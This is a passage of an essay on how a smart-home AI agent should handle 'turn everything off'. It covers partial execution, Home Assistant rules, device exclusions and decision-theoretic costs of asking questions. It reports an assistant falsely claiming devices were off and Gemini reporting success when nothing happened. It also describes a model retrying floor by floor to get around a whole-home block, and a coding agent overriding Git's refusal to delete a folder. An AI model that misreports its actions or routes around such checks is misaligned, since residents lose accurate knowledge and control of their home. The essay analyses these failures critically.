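That takes about 17 seconds to say, which is long for someone going to bed. The agent gives reasons only for the computer and Plug 3, the two devices the speaker is most likely to argue about. It also names the concentrator, which nobody would want off tonight, because the speaker may not know the agent can control it.

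After a week of full reports, the household will want something shorter. The agent could cut the report to "Four things off, the usual ones still on" and return to the full version when the list changes, for example when somebody adds a plug in the garage. If the person who gave the command has already left the house, the agent should send the full list to their phone.

### Leaving a device alone is also a decision

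Leaving every doubtful device on could mean a hot oven all night, even though partial execution looks cautious because the agent does less than the speaker asked. The table sorts the eleven devices by how much harm would result from wrongly turning each one off and from wrongly leaving it on.

| | Little harm if wrongly left on | Serious harm if wrongly left on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little harm if wrongly switched off | Lamps, television: switch off, as asked | Space heater, oven: switch off |
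| Serious harm if wrongly switched off | Freezer, computer, heating, router, alarm, concentrator: leave on | Perhaps Plug 3: find out what it is |

The oven is a slightly awkward fit for its cell, since switching it off could ruin somebody's dinner. But anyone in the kitchen will see that it is off and can turn it back on, whereas an oven left on could start a fire while everyone is asleep.

Plug 3 is difficult because it could be powering a second heater, which is unsafe to leave on, or a second medical machine, which is unsafe to turn off. If the plug is drawing almost no power, leaving it on for the night is reasonable. If it is drawing a steady 1,500 watts, it may well be a heater, and the agent should tell somebody now rather than mention it at the end of a list. Whether the agent should ask about a device or leave it on without asking depends on how much the question would disturb the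 household.

The table treats the devices as independent, but some depend on others. If the agent leaves the alarm on and switches off the router, the camera may keep recording but can't alert anyone outside the house. The agent has to decide on such devices together.

### Delay, undo and order

An agent can make partial execution safer by delaying some of the actions it takes. In *Build the Undo First*, an essay on AI agents, Safahi (2026) gives the example of email services that let people "unsend" a message for a few seconds. A home agent could allow a similar grace period before switching off a device somebody may be using, such as the television in another room. If a resident turns up a space heater during that period, the agent should take this as an objection and cancel the heater's shutoff.

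A grace period helps only if the person who would object is awake and hears the announcement, so it doesn't protect the sleeping patient. A fixed delay doesn't suit the computer either, because its job might need ten minutes or six hours. The agent could offer to shut the computer down when the job finishes, which may be what the speaker would have asked for if they had remembered the job.

Before it switches anything, the agent should save the state of each device, so that "undo that" restores the lamps to their old brightness instead of just turning them on. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to prefer steps they can reverse themselves over steps the user would have to reverse. In a home, this favors switching off a lamp, which the agent can turn back on, over switching off an appliance that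 stays off after its power returns until somebody presses a button.

Undo is most useful where mistakes do the least harm. People notice at once that a lamp has gone out and can ask for it to be turned back on, but they won't notice that the freezer is off until they open it.

The order of the commands matters most for the router. In a September 2025 version of its code, Home Assistant runs the calls for a group of devices in parallel, so a single command to "all the switches" doesn't turn them off in a set order. To turn the router off last, an agent has to leave it out of the group, wait for the other devices to respond, and then switch it off separately. The agent should give its report before it does this, because it may not be able to afterwards. In the example home, the agent leaves the router on, which also keeps the undo command and the phone message working.

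For the rest, the agent should begin with the devices that are easiest to restore. If the connection drops halfway through, the devices it has already turned off will be the ones that somebody can most easily turn back on. OpenAI's 2025 guidance similarly instructs models taking irreversible steps to prepare for a crash or stop request mid-task by backing up first or keeping a clear record of what they have done and how to reverse it.

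### Emergency stops and circuits that stay live

Engineers who design industrial machines have long had to decide what should stay on when a machine is turned off. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops (the red buttons on factory machines), requires that pressing the button stop the dangerous motion without creating new hazards. Cutting the power can be dangerous. For example, an electromagnet holding up a steel plate will drop it if the current stops. The emergency stop therefore mustn't disable such holding devices, brakes, or the equipment for freeing a trapped person.

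The standard permits two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts the power to the moving parts immediately. The other keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it once the motion has stopped. The second is better for a heavy blade that would otherwise coast for a minute. An agent that lets the computer finish its job before shutting it down does something similar, though with much less at stake. An emergency stop normally covers the whole machine, but designers may limit a button to one part of a production line if stopping all the linked machines would create further hazards.

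IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, covers a different switch, which disconnects the whole machine from its supply, usually so that somebody can work on it. Designers may leave certain circuits live when this switch is off. These include circuits for the lights and tool sockets that a repair worker needs, and for equipment that has to keep running, such as heaters that keep a material at the right temperature or devices that store a program. The heaters and storage devices are fairly similar to the freezer and the computer in the example home.

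Designers who use this exception must put a permanent warning label near the main switch, include a matching statement in the maintenance manual, and take a further step, such as marking or separating the live circuits. Without the label, a worker could turn off the main switch, assume the whole machine was dead, and touch a live wire.

This precedent supports two parts of partial execution. An "off" control can have exceptions even where people's lives depend on it, and anyone who makes an exception must warn the user. The precedent gives much less support to letting an agent choose the exceptions. An engineer chooses them once, for a machine whose wiring is known, and other people can check the drawings before anybody presses the switch. The home agent has to decide late at night, using a list of names that may be out of date. In this respect, the standards are a better model for an exemption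 list that the owner writes in advance than for exceptions the agent chooses.

The agent should turn off more devices for a speaker who smells burning than for one who is going to bed. IEC 60204-1 distinguishes an emergency stop from "emergency switching off", which cuts the electricity where there is a risk of electric shock or another electrical danger. If the speaker says "turn everything off, something's burning", the agent should leave on only what somebody needs to stay alive, and tell the speaker to use the breaker and get that person out.

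### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Many home agents run on general-purpose language models, so their behavior depends partly on what developers train those models to do. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version expands the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, the unintended results of a model's actions.

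In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI moved its principle on side effects from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the "user" level, where they can override it explicitly. Mowshowitz was sad to see this change, but it suits a home. The agent should leave the freezer on by default, but turn it off if the owner says "the freezer too, it's empty."

It suits the oxygen concentrator less well, because the person giving the order isn't the one who needs the oxygen. OpenAI's new list of values includes "care", which Newsroom America reports means attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The root level still includes physical harm, although Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI now emphasizes it less there. A user's permission to ignore side effects shouldn't be enough for an agent to turn off a patient's oxygen.

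Mowshowitz also quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticizes both a model that "follows instructions only literally" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An agent that leaves the freezer on avoids the first fault, but it avoids the second only if it tells the user that it did so, because otherwise it has made the decision privately.

The older version has more detail on how to handle a doubtful task. When a model can't meet one instruction, OpenAI wants it to say so and then try to follow the others. This rule is about instructions the model is unable to carry out, so it doesn't support partial execution here, because the home agent can switch off the freezer. A closer match is the advice that agents should be cautious when a user's goals are unclear and limit the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

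In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gives a bulk command to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete six months of old promotional emails. In the approved answer, the model offers to list the newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then waits for the user to agree before doing even the safe part. The example therefore gives partial execution only indirect support, through the preference for a reversible substitute. But OpenAI also warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve every request automatically. Turning off a lamp seems trivial enough to do without asking.

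Claude's constitution (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) is Anthropic's document on how its models should think and behave. It ranks being ethical, which includes being honest, above being helpful. It recommends special caution about destructive actions, because a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. On long tasks, it advises Claude to look for ways to keep working while it waits, for instance by making its choices clear and reversible. An agent that turns off the lamps while it waits for an answer about the computer fits this advice well.

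They also advise Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task rather than abandon the task midway, since a half-finished job can do more harm than a finished one or none at all. They compare this to a surgeon, who should decline an operation rather than stop partway through. "Turn everything off" is mostly unlike surgery, because stopping with the lights off and the freezer still running isn't dangerous. But the advice still means the agent should sort all eleven devices before it turns any off, so that it doesn't discover the concentrator at the seventh call, when the router is already off.

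These documents describe what the two companies are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and a company that builds a home assistant on one of these models adds its own instructions and tools. The documents are therefore weak evidence of what a particular smart speaker will do.

### A dark house that isn't off

The main objection to partial execution is that the speaker may believe everything is off. The agent turns off the lamps and the television, which people can see, and leaves on the devices that are silent or in another room, so the house looks as it would if the agent had obeyed completely. A refusal doesn't have this problem, because the lamps stay lit and the speaker can see that the command has failed.

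Somebody could get hurt if the speaker wrongly thinks Plug 3 is off. The speaker might leave for two weeks with an iron plugged into it, or reach behind the furniture to repair the connected appliance without unplugging it first. (They should unplug it whatever the agent reports, but people take shortcuts.) The warning label in IEC 60204-1 exists to prevent this sort of mistake, and the agent's report has to serve the same purpose. The safety of partial execution therefore depends on the report's accuracy, and there are good reasons to doubt that reports will be accurate.

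In September 2026, dozens of people complained on Reddit that Gemini had stopped controlling their homes from their smartwatches. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) describes how Gemini told users it had carried out their commands when nothing had happened. One user saw this with lights, air conditioning, a vacuum and other devices. Gemini worked normally through phones and smart speakers, and Google's Home app worked on the watches, so neither the devices nor the watches seem to have been at fault.

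Complaints on Reddit show that a major commercial assistant can report success without checking the result, though they can't show how many users had the problem. Somebody in bed who told their watch to turn off the space heater would have heard that it was off while it kept running. The research assistant Sasha made the same kind of false report when it left a robot vacuum on and told its user that all devices were off.

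When an agent carries out only part of a command, leaving something out of its report may be worse than falsely claiming success, since the report is mainly meant to tell the speaker what the agent didn't do. A model could switch off the right four devices and then list only five of the seven it left on, and the speaker might have no way to tell that two were missing. A designer who relies on the model to list all seven every night takes that risk.

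The model may also get bad information from the controller. Home Assistant's September 2025 code lists the devices that a group command reached separately from the ones where it failed, which is what a partial report needs. But it waits only 0.2 seconds for each call, long enough to catch an invalid request but not for the device to finish, so a slow failure can be listed as a success. The code also appears to match devices to results unreliably, because it goes through the devices in their original order but takes the results in the order they arrive. If the command fails for the television but not for the lamp, the list of failures could name the lamp.

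### Taking the report away from the model

Every policy needs honest reports, as a defender of partial execution can point out. The people with the watches had asked for ordinary things, and a literal agent that announces "everything is off" when the space heater is still running does just as much harm. But partial execution relies on reports more often, because it leaves devices on every night. A literal agent intends to leave nothing on, so its report matters only when something fails.

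The better reply is that ordinary software can write the list instead of the language model. It can record which devices were on before the command, wait a few seconds after the last call, read every device's state again, and put the names of those still on into a fixed sentence. The model can add a reason, such as the computer's unfinished job, but it can't drop a device from the list. This check would have caught Sasha's robot, and probably the fault on the watches too, because the lamps would still have shown as on.

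The readings can be wrong as well. Some devices, including many that take commands by infrared, never report their state, so the controller shows the state it last commanded, whether or not the command worked. A smart plug can confirm that it has cut the power, or that the appliance is drawing none, but an appliance with its own battery may still be running. The software can list only the devices that have been added to it. A gas stove or an old iron in an ordinary socket won't appear, so the agent should name the devices that are off and never say that everything is off.

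An accurate report is also no use if nobody takes it in. The person who gave the command may be out of the door, half asleep, or so used to the nightly message that they no longer listen to it. A small screen by the front door showing what is still on would be closer to the engineers' label than a spoken sentence, because it would still be there in the morning and the other residents could read it too.

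## The case for refusing, or for putting devices out of reach

Partial execution still relies on the agent to sort the eleven devices correctly, and some owners would rather not leave that decision to the agent. The controller could reject any command aimed at the whole home, or the owner could exclude the freezer and the oxygen concentrator from bulk commands. In both cases, a rule set beforehand determines what happens, however the language model interprets "everything".

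Refusal by a fixed rule doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Trail, the local system that turns down doubtful commands, still acts when its model is confident and wrong.

The argument gets stronger if people use the command often. Suppose an agent handles the concentrator correctly on 99.9% of nights, and the household says "turn everything off" every night. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

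1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31

Real mistakes probably aren't independent, because the same model reads the same device names each night. A household might go years without one and then have several in a week after somebody renames a plug. But if the agent can't switch the plug, its error rate doesn't matter.

### How Home Assistant rejects "everything"

Home Assistant's code has a rule against whole-home commands. In a copy from September 2025, the code handles a spoken command to a group by collecting the limits on it, such as a name, room, floor or domain. If the name is "all", the code discards it. If no limits remain, it stops with the error "Service handler cannot target all devices".

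"Turn off all the lights" passes this check because "light" limits the command to one type of device. In a log from *Help Controlling Fans with Assist*, the software receives the Spanish for "turn off all the fans" as the name "all" and the domain "fan", so "fan" still limits the command after the code drops "all". The fans' owner couldn't turn them all on, though nothing in the log suggests that a safety rule was responsible.

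The table applies the September 2025 rule to the example home, assuming that the owner has exposed every device.

| Request | Limit left | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | None | Rejected |
| All lights | Domain | The lamps go off |
| All switches | Domain | The space heater, freezer, computer, router, concentrator and Plug 3 go off |
| Everything on one floor | Floor | Every device on that floor that accepts "off" goes off |

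The rule blocks the vague command but allows "all switches", which cuts off the patient's oxygen. It checks only whether the request has a limit, not how many devices are affected or what they do. In a single-story house, a command for one floor can reach the whole home. The rule would also reject "everything" even if the owner had exposed only two lamps to the agent.

A language model may also get around the rule without anyone intending it to. If the model responds to the error by trying again floor by floor, each call is limited to one floor and passes the check. Gaubert's coding agent did something similar when it overrode Git's refusal to delete a folder. The September 2025 check is applied to each call separately, so to prevent this the software would have to add up everything the model switches in response to one sentence.

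Home Assistant has had more than a dozen monthly releases since then, and any of them could have changed the rule. An owner who wants to rely on the rule should first test it with only lamps exposed.

### When leaving out a line meant "all"

Home Assistant used to have a more dangerous rule for people who wrote their own automations. An action normally names an operation and its targets, but if the owner left out the targets, Home Assistant applied the operation to every entity of that type. One owner made this mistake twice, most recently in an experimental dashboard card, and turned on every switch in the house, including sirens and pumps.

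By then the project was already phasing out the shortcut and asking people to write "all" instead. The owner asked how to enforce the new rule early. According to Home Assistant's *Actions in automations and scripts*, a target must now contain at least one entity, device, room, floor or label. The change is sensible because forgetting a line is an easy mistake that shouldn't have the widest possible effect, while someone who types "all" has at least thought about it.

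The owner who started the thread *Disable "All Lights" actions?* wanted the same protection for voice commands. Their microphones were already assigned to rooms, but the assistant still sometimes switched every light in a house where somebody was usually sleeping or working. The owner thought this could happen when the software misheard a room's name as one that didn't exist, such as "Gym room" for "Jim's Room". Another person in the thread had asked for the "Hall Light", and the assistant said it was turning on 65 lights.

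In the September 2025 code, an unknown room makes the command fail. If the owner's explanation is right, the room name was probably dropped at an earlier step, leaving only "lights". The rule against whole-home commands wouldn't block the resulting command, because "light" counts as a limit.

The software could catch some of these cases if it kept the word "all" until later in processing. Once it discards that word, it can't distinguish "all the lights", a request for the whole house, from plain "lights", which may be a command with the room name missing. A stricter rule could require "all" for a whole-home command and otherwise apply the command only to the speaker's room, though it would still fail if the software misheard another word as "all".

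### Banning phrases

Owners have also tried to block particular sentences. In *Voice Assist*, a parent describes children who had discovered that saying "turn office light off" switched every light in the home, although the same command from the parent changed only the office light. Someone suggested a custom command for "all lights" that would only reply "I'm sorry Dave I can't do that". Whether this would have helped depends on how the software interpreted the children's speech, since they never said "all lights".

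*Stop google from turning on all lights* shows how this can fail. The owner set the assistant to respond to "turn on all the lights" by telling the speaker to say "I really need all the lights on" instead. A child got past it by adding "please". Two weeks later, the owner was still finding phrases that lit the whole house, most recently "turn on the lights", and was "back to square one".

One reply suggested registering the lights as switches, so that a command for "all lights" would not affect them. But they would then be included in "all switches", along with any freezer or router on a smart plug.

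People can word a request in too many ways to ban them all. It is easier to block the operation itself, because every wording has to lead to a call that switches a device.

### Hiding a device from the assistant

Before the September 2025 code switches a group, it drops every entity that the owner hasn't exposed to the assistant in use. Ordinary software does this, so the model can't bypass it. The owner in the "all lights" thread gave the example of a toaster, which a model can't leave on if it can't turn it on.

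Others in the thread recommended better prompting, and one insisted that careful instructions could stop the model from ever defaulting to all the lights. Good instructions probably reduce mistakes, but they rely on the model to follow them, and the owner wanted protection for when it didn't. When the owner asked the model which tools it had, it "ended up triggering everything, not just the lights", which an instruction about lights might not have covered.

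The same owner pointed out a drawback of hiding devices. If they noticed from the hallway that the bedroom lights were on, they wanted to be able to turn them off by voice. Hiding those lights would stop the owner from doing so, whether by accident or on purpose. The owner was even considering taking the roommates' bedroom lights off the network. Homey, which makes a home controller, lets owners exclude devices from Google Assistant, which has the same drawback.

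Hiding devices from the agent works best for those that people never operate by voice, which include several of the most important devices in the example home. Nobody needs to switch off the concentrator or the freezer from another room, so hiding them loses almost nothing. Hiding the lights would be a real loss. Hiding also suits the central heating less well, since people often want to change the temperature from bed.

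The agent's report can also omit hidden devices. If somebody asks for a hidden device by name, the assistant answers "Sorry, … is not exposed", according to Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist*. A command to a group produces no such warning, because the September 2025 code returns the devices it matched and leaves the list of unmatched ones empty. Somebody who turned off "all the switches" would be told that the command had worked, but not that it had skipped a space heater another resident had hidden.

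If a plug measures electricity, the owner can expose its power sensor to the agent and hide its switch. The agent can then still report that the concentrator is running, but can't turn it off. This would also suit the owners who put servers and fridges on smart plugs only to measure their power use.

All of this depends on what the assistant can reach by default. An older request, *Assist*, complained that the assistant automatically gained access to anything new. The suggested workaround was to shut down Home Assistant and edit one of its internal files. Exposure is now officially opt-in, but shortening a long list of exposed entities may be slow. *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* reports finding only a one-at-a-time control for this in the settings and turns to undocumented commands. Home Assistant does describe a button for exposing several entities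 at once, so the post may be out of date.

Linwood, the owner with the exposed door lock, removed most of the items from Google by excluding whole domains. This is quick but imprecise. In the example home, hiding all the switches would protect the freezer and the concentrator, but it would also prevent the agent from turning off the space heater.

Home Assistant advises owners to expose as few entities as they can, mainly because a long list slows name matching and makes each request to a language model more expensive. Owners therefore have a reason to keep the list short even if they never think about safety.

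### Leaving devices out of one command

Since November 2026, Home Assistant owners have had an option that doesn't require hiding anything. *2026.11*, that month's release notes (Nijhof, 2026), describes how an automation or script can target a group but exclude chosen entities, devices, rooms, floors or labels. Home Assistant works out the exclusions each time the action runs, so if the owner excludes the kitchen and later adds a light there, the new light is left out too. The editor shows how many entities each exclusion removes and lists any exclusions that have no effect.

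For some time, owners had wanted a way to exclude some devices from a group. In *Exclude label/entity/device etc from action*, the requester wanted to turn off a whole floor except for the Christmas lights, and thought aquariums and security lights would need to be excluded too. Another user couldn't set up a floor-wide trigger for the heating and cooling because the refrigerator and freezer were on the same floor.

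One workaround at the time was to turn everything off and then turn the exceptions back on. This is harmless for Christmas lights, but in the example home it would destroy the computer's unfinished work and briefly stop the oxygen. If the concentrator needs someone to press a button after a power cut, the oxygen would not come back on by itself.

With the new option, the owner of the example home could write a script called "everything off" that targets every floor but excludes devices labelled "always on". The owner would put that label on the freezer, the heating, the router, the alarm and the concentrator. People could still adjust the heating by name, so the script avoids the main drawback of hiding devices.

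But the exclusion applies only when the script runs. If the agent can also switch the plugs directly, it may do that instead, and the label won't stop it. The owner should therefore hide the concentrator's switch from the agent as well.

A label works less well for the computer, which should stay on only until its job is done. A member of the Home Assistant team said during planning that they would keep the feature simple and not work on "rule-based exclusions" for now. An owner with some skill can add a condition that checks whether the job is still running, but most people are more likely to exempt the computer permanently and turn it off by hand.

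### PINs, risk and who is speaking

Google and Amazon protect some devices with extra checks. Alexa asks for a spoken PIN before it unlocks a door, but not before it locks one. Google lets device makers choose between a request for confirmation and a PIN. These checks work well when the danger is that a stranger or a child will open the house.

PINs are less useful for "turn everything off". A company that makes smart plugs doesn't know what its customers will connect to them, so it has no reason to require a PIN for "off". A household would also soon tire of giving a PIN every bedtime, and saying it aloud in the living room would reveal it to everyone there.

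A device can need protection against one operation but not its opposite, as a door lock does against unlocking. *Tyche* (Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to permissions for home apps. Permission systems usually group operations by function, so an app that needs to lock the door can also unlock it. Tyche groups them by risk instead. Rahmati and colleagues asked experts and paid online workers to rank the risks of operations on Samsung's SmartThings platform, and the two groups largely agreed.

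Permissions like these could let an agent in the example home turn the space heater off but not on, and the freezer on but not off. "Turn everything off" would then leave the freezer running, and "turn everything on" would not turn on the heater. Somebody would have to set a smart plug's risk according to what it powers.

People also want different limits depending on who gives the command. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) asked 425 people online who should be able to use which functions of a smart home. The answers varied greatly between functions of the same device and between users, such as a spouse, a child, a babysitter or a neighbor. Some people wanted the rules to depend on the time of day or on where someone was. People might not bother to set up such detailed rules at home, but their survey answers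 suggest that many households wouldn't want the alarm to turn off when a babysitter says "turn everything off."

Rules like these require the system to identify who is speaking. Home Assistant can't do this when a command comes through a voice satellite, a standalone device with a microphone, because the satellite isn't signed in to anyone's account. The Home Assistant phone app is signed in, so an owner could keep the riskier operations there and limit the satellites to what they would let any visitor do. This would have stopped the child who turned off the family's network settings, but the parents would also have lost voice control of those settings.

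### Lists that miss what matters

An exemption list protects only the devices that somebody put on it. In *WTH isn't there a "except..." for turn off/on ?*, a Home Assistant user advised against exclusions before the project had added them. The user's example was an automation that turns on the living room lights except for the side table lamps. If the owner later bought another lamp, the automation wouldn't exclude it, and the owner would have to correct every automation that used the exception.

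The 2026 version partly solves this, because it automatically leaves out any new device in an excluded room. But each device has to be labelled separately, so if a resident buys a second concentrator for another bedroom and forgets to label it, the "everything off" script will switch it off.

The power cuts in Texas in February 2021 are a much larger example of an incomplete list. During a severe cold spell, the state's grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them for days. Utilities try to spare circuits that supply critical sites such as hospitals, but they can do this only for sites they know are critical.

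The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversee the reliability of the US grid, later found that most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed had not been identified as critical. Some of these facilities lost electricity in the cuts, which reduced the supply of gas to power stations and made the electricity shortage worse. Equipment freezing up was a bigger cause of the gas shortage, so a complete list of critical facilities would not have prevented the crisis.

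The gas facilities were easy to miss because their importance came from what depended on them. The router in the example home is easy to miss for the same reason. It looks like a convenience, and an owner making a list might think only of the freezer and the concentrator, even though the other Wi-Fi plugs and the camera's alerts depend on the router. A careful owner would ask what else depends on each device.

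People who favor fixed rules can reasonably reply that the owner can reverse the list and name only the devices that "everything" may turn off, as the literalist suggested. An unlabeled second concentrator and Plug 3 would then keep running.

This doesn't remove the risk, because a newly bought space heater would also stay on. For most new devices, though, staying on overnight does less harm than losing power without warning, and most owners have few enough heaters and cooking appliances to remember to add them. The agent could also point out new devices and ask, at some time other than bedtime, whether "everything" should include them.

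An incomplete list is also better than none. The Texas utilities' lists left out the gas facilities, but that didn't make the hospitals on them worse off. In the example home, hiding the concentrator's switch from the agent protects the patient even if the owner forgets every other device, and the agent can still use its judgment about the computer.

A ban on whole-home commands is harder to defend. If the controller rejects "turn everything off" and does nothing else, the concentrator and the freezer are safe, but the oven and the space heater stay on. A person still in the room will hear the refusal and can name the devices to turn off instead, but someone who has already left won't hear it.

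## What errors and questions cost

Every approach so far either makes some mistakes or asks some questions, and comparing the approaches requires measuring both on the same scale. Eric Horvitz showed how to do this for office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), and recent work on AI agents uses much the same reasoning.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's example is LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

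Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, u, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then:

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of doing nothing = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected values of acting and waiting are two straight lines on a graph against p. The program should wait below the probability where they cross and act above it. Asking adds a third line. A question about an unwanted action usually bothers people less than the action would, but a question before a wanted action wastes a little of their time. Asking is therefore best in the middle, so the program needs two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting.

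Both thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment form is more annoying to someone who is concentrating, so LookOut needs a higher probability before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more if LookOut fails to act, so the threshold is lower.

The rule applied earlier to the lamp, the freezer and the oven works the same way. Let q be the probability that the speaker wants a device off, a the loss if the agent wrongly switches it off, and b the loss if it wrongly leaves it on. Switching the device off has an expected loss of (1 − q)a, and leaving it on has an expected loss of qb. These are equal when q = a / (a + b). If the agent doesn't ask, it should switch the device off only when q is higher than a / (a + b).

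Even when the agent makes the better choice for a device, the smaller of the two losses remains. One reliable question can remove this loss for several devices at once, so a question that costs c is worth asking if the remaining losses for those devices total more than c.

### Five devices with invented numbers

All the values in this table are invented. One unit is the nuisance of getting out of bed to turn off a lamp, and being asked a question counts as 0.3 units.

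| Device | q | a | b | Best choice without asking | Remaining loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp | 0.98 | 0.1 | 1 | Off | 0.002 |
| Freezer | 0.05 | 200 | 0.5 | On | 0.025 |
| Computer | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | On | 0.5 |
| Heating, in frost | 0.5 | 300 | 10 | On | 5 |
| Plug 3 | 0.89 | Depends | Depends | On | 0.88 |

The agent assigns a 90% probability that Plug 3 powers a lamp and a 10% probability that it powers a freezer, with the same values as the lamp and freezer above. Leaving the plug on has an expected loss of about 0.88, because the speaker probably wants the lamp off. Switching it off has an expected loss of about 19, nearly all of it from the chance of a freezer. The agent should therefore leave the plug on, even though the speaker would probably want it off.

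The computer, the heating and Plug 3 are each worth a question. The freezer again isn't, because leaving it on costs so little.

A question about one device is worthwhile when q lies between two limits:

c/b < q < 1 − c/a

These are Horvitz's two thresholds, written in terms of losses.

| Device | Ask if q is between |
| --- | --- |
| Lamp | Never |
| Freezer | 0.6 and 0.9985 |
| Computer | 0.3 and 0.985 |
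| Heating, in frost | 0.03 and 0.999 |

The agent should never ask about the lamp alone, because correcting a wrong guess takes the speaker less effort than answering. It should ask about the freezer if it has reason to think the speaker wants it off, for example because the freezer is empty and the speaker will be away for a month. But a question can never save more than the smaller of a and b, which is 0.5 for the freezer. If the speaker is tired enough that a question costs 0.6, the agent shouldn't ask about the freezer, however likely it is that the speaker wants it off.

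### Changing the numbers

In July, with no risk of frost, the loss from wrongly switching off the heating might be 0.5 instead of 300. With q and b unchanged, the agent should now switch it off, and the remaining loss of 0.25 is too small to justify a question.

The agent should leave Plug 3 on if the chance that it powers a freezer is more than about 1 in 195. Asking is worthwhile if that chance is between about 1 in 640 and 71%. Believing that an unknown plug probably powers a lamp is therefore not enough to justify switching it off.

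If a question costs 2 because the speaker is half asleep, the computer and Plug 3 no longer justify one by themselves. The heating still does, and the agent can then ask about all three devices at once. Small doubts can also add up, so four devices with a remaining loss of 0.1 each would together justify one question that costs 0.3.

The oxygen concentrator doesn't fit the formula well. If wrongly switching it off costs 100,000 and wrongly leaving it on costs 0.5, the agent should switch it off only if q is above 99.9995%. A larger number would only raise the threshold, though some people will object to measuring a patient's oxygen in trips to a lamp. The formula also treats switching off as harmless whenever the speaker wants it, but the patient needs the oxygen regardless.

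Adding up losses device by device also ignores that an agent's steps often depend on each other. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) points out this problem with Horvitz's model, which covers single decisions. In the example home, switching off the router does more harm if the agent has left the alarm on.

### Wrong answers

The calculation so far assumes that the speaker answers correctly. Suppose instead that they give the wrong answer with probability e, and the agent always does what they say. The expected cost of asking is then:

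c + e × [(1 − q)a + qb]

For the heating, the part in square brackets is 155. If 1% of answers are wrong, the total cost of asking is about 1.9, compared with 5 for leaving the heating on without asking. If 12% are wrong, the total for asking rises to about 19. The two options are equal when about 3% of answers are wrong.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on how AI agents should learn a person's preferences, gives a simpler version of this formula in which every mistake costs one unit. The cost of always asking is then the cost of the question plus the error rate. This version can't represent the heating example, where a wrong "off" costs 30 times as much as a wrong "on".

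Error rates above 3% do occur. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, assigned people a product to find in an online store and had a program ask them yes/no questions about it. In one version of the experiment, with 53 participants, 17% of the answers contradicted the product's description. In another, with 48 participants, 12% did. People chose "not sure" about 10% of the time in each version. Wrong answers took about as long as right ones (7.1 seconds versus 6.6), so an agent could hardly have used response time to spot them.

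These participants answered from memory about a product someone else had chosen. People should be better at saying whether they want their own heating on, but may be worse at saying what Plug 3 powers.

A more careful agent would treat the answer as evidence rather than an order. With even odds and a 12% error rate, "turn it off" raises q for the heating from 0.5 to 0.88. The threshold is 0.97, so the agent should still leave the heating on. Since neither answer can change what the agent does, it shouldn't have asked.

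The agent could ask again, but only if the first answer is "off": "The pipes could freeze tonight. Turn off the heating anyway?" If errors in the two answers are independent, the expected cost is about 3.7, which is better than 5. But they may not be independent. Someone who has forgotten about the frost will make the same mistake twice, so the second question has to mention it.

### Slow answers and later corrections

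Waiting for an answer can also do harm. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) counts both the interruption and the delay as harms of asking a question. In the example home, a few extra seconds of heating do almost no harm. But if something is burning and does one unit of harm every second, a seven-second wait for an answer does 7 units of harm, more than a question about the heating could prevent.

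The agent can also act first and let the speaker correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called REVOIR that compares the expected benefit of asking a question with that of acting and then hearing a correction. In tests on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no advantage when the simulated user could correct a bad answer with little effort.

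REVOIR was also tested on household tasks where users had preferences that the agent didn't know. It satisfied 56–59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and did so with about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. The users were language models, so the results don't measure how much the questions would bother people.

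Easy correction, like an undo command, helps only when people can see or hear that a device has been turned off. If the agent wrongly turns off a silent device such as the freezer, people may not notice, and the mistake could still do its full harm (a).

### How much a question bothers people

The calculation needs a value for c, which researchers usually choose themselves. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a rule like the one above and tested it with several values of c. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds in 18 of 20 conditions. This supports the method, but a household would still need to know its own c.

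The shoppers took an average of 7.1 seconds to answer each question. At that rate, one question every night takes about 43 minutes a year, and a question about each of the eleven devices takes almost eight hours. Questions also tire people. The shoppers answered an average of 11 questions per product in the first version and 21 in the second, where their own mistakes misled the program, and the share who said they stopped because they were tired of questions rose from 14% to 34%. These shoppers wanted to find the product, whereas somebody who says "turn everything off" probably wants the conversation to end.

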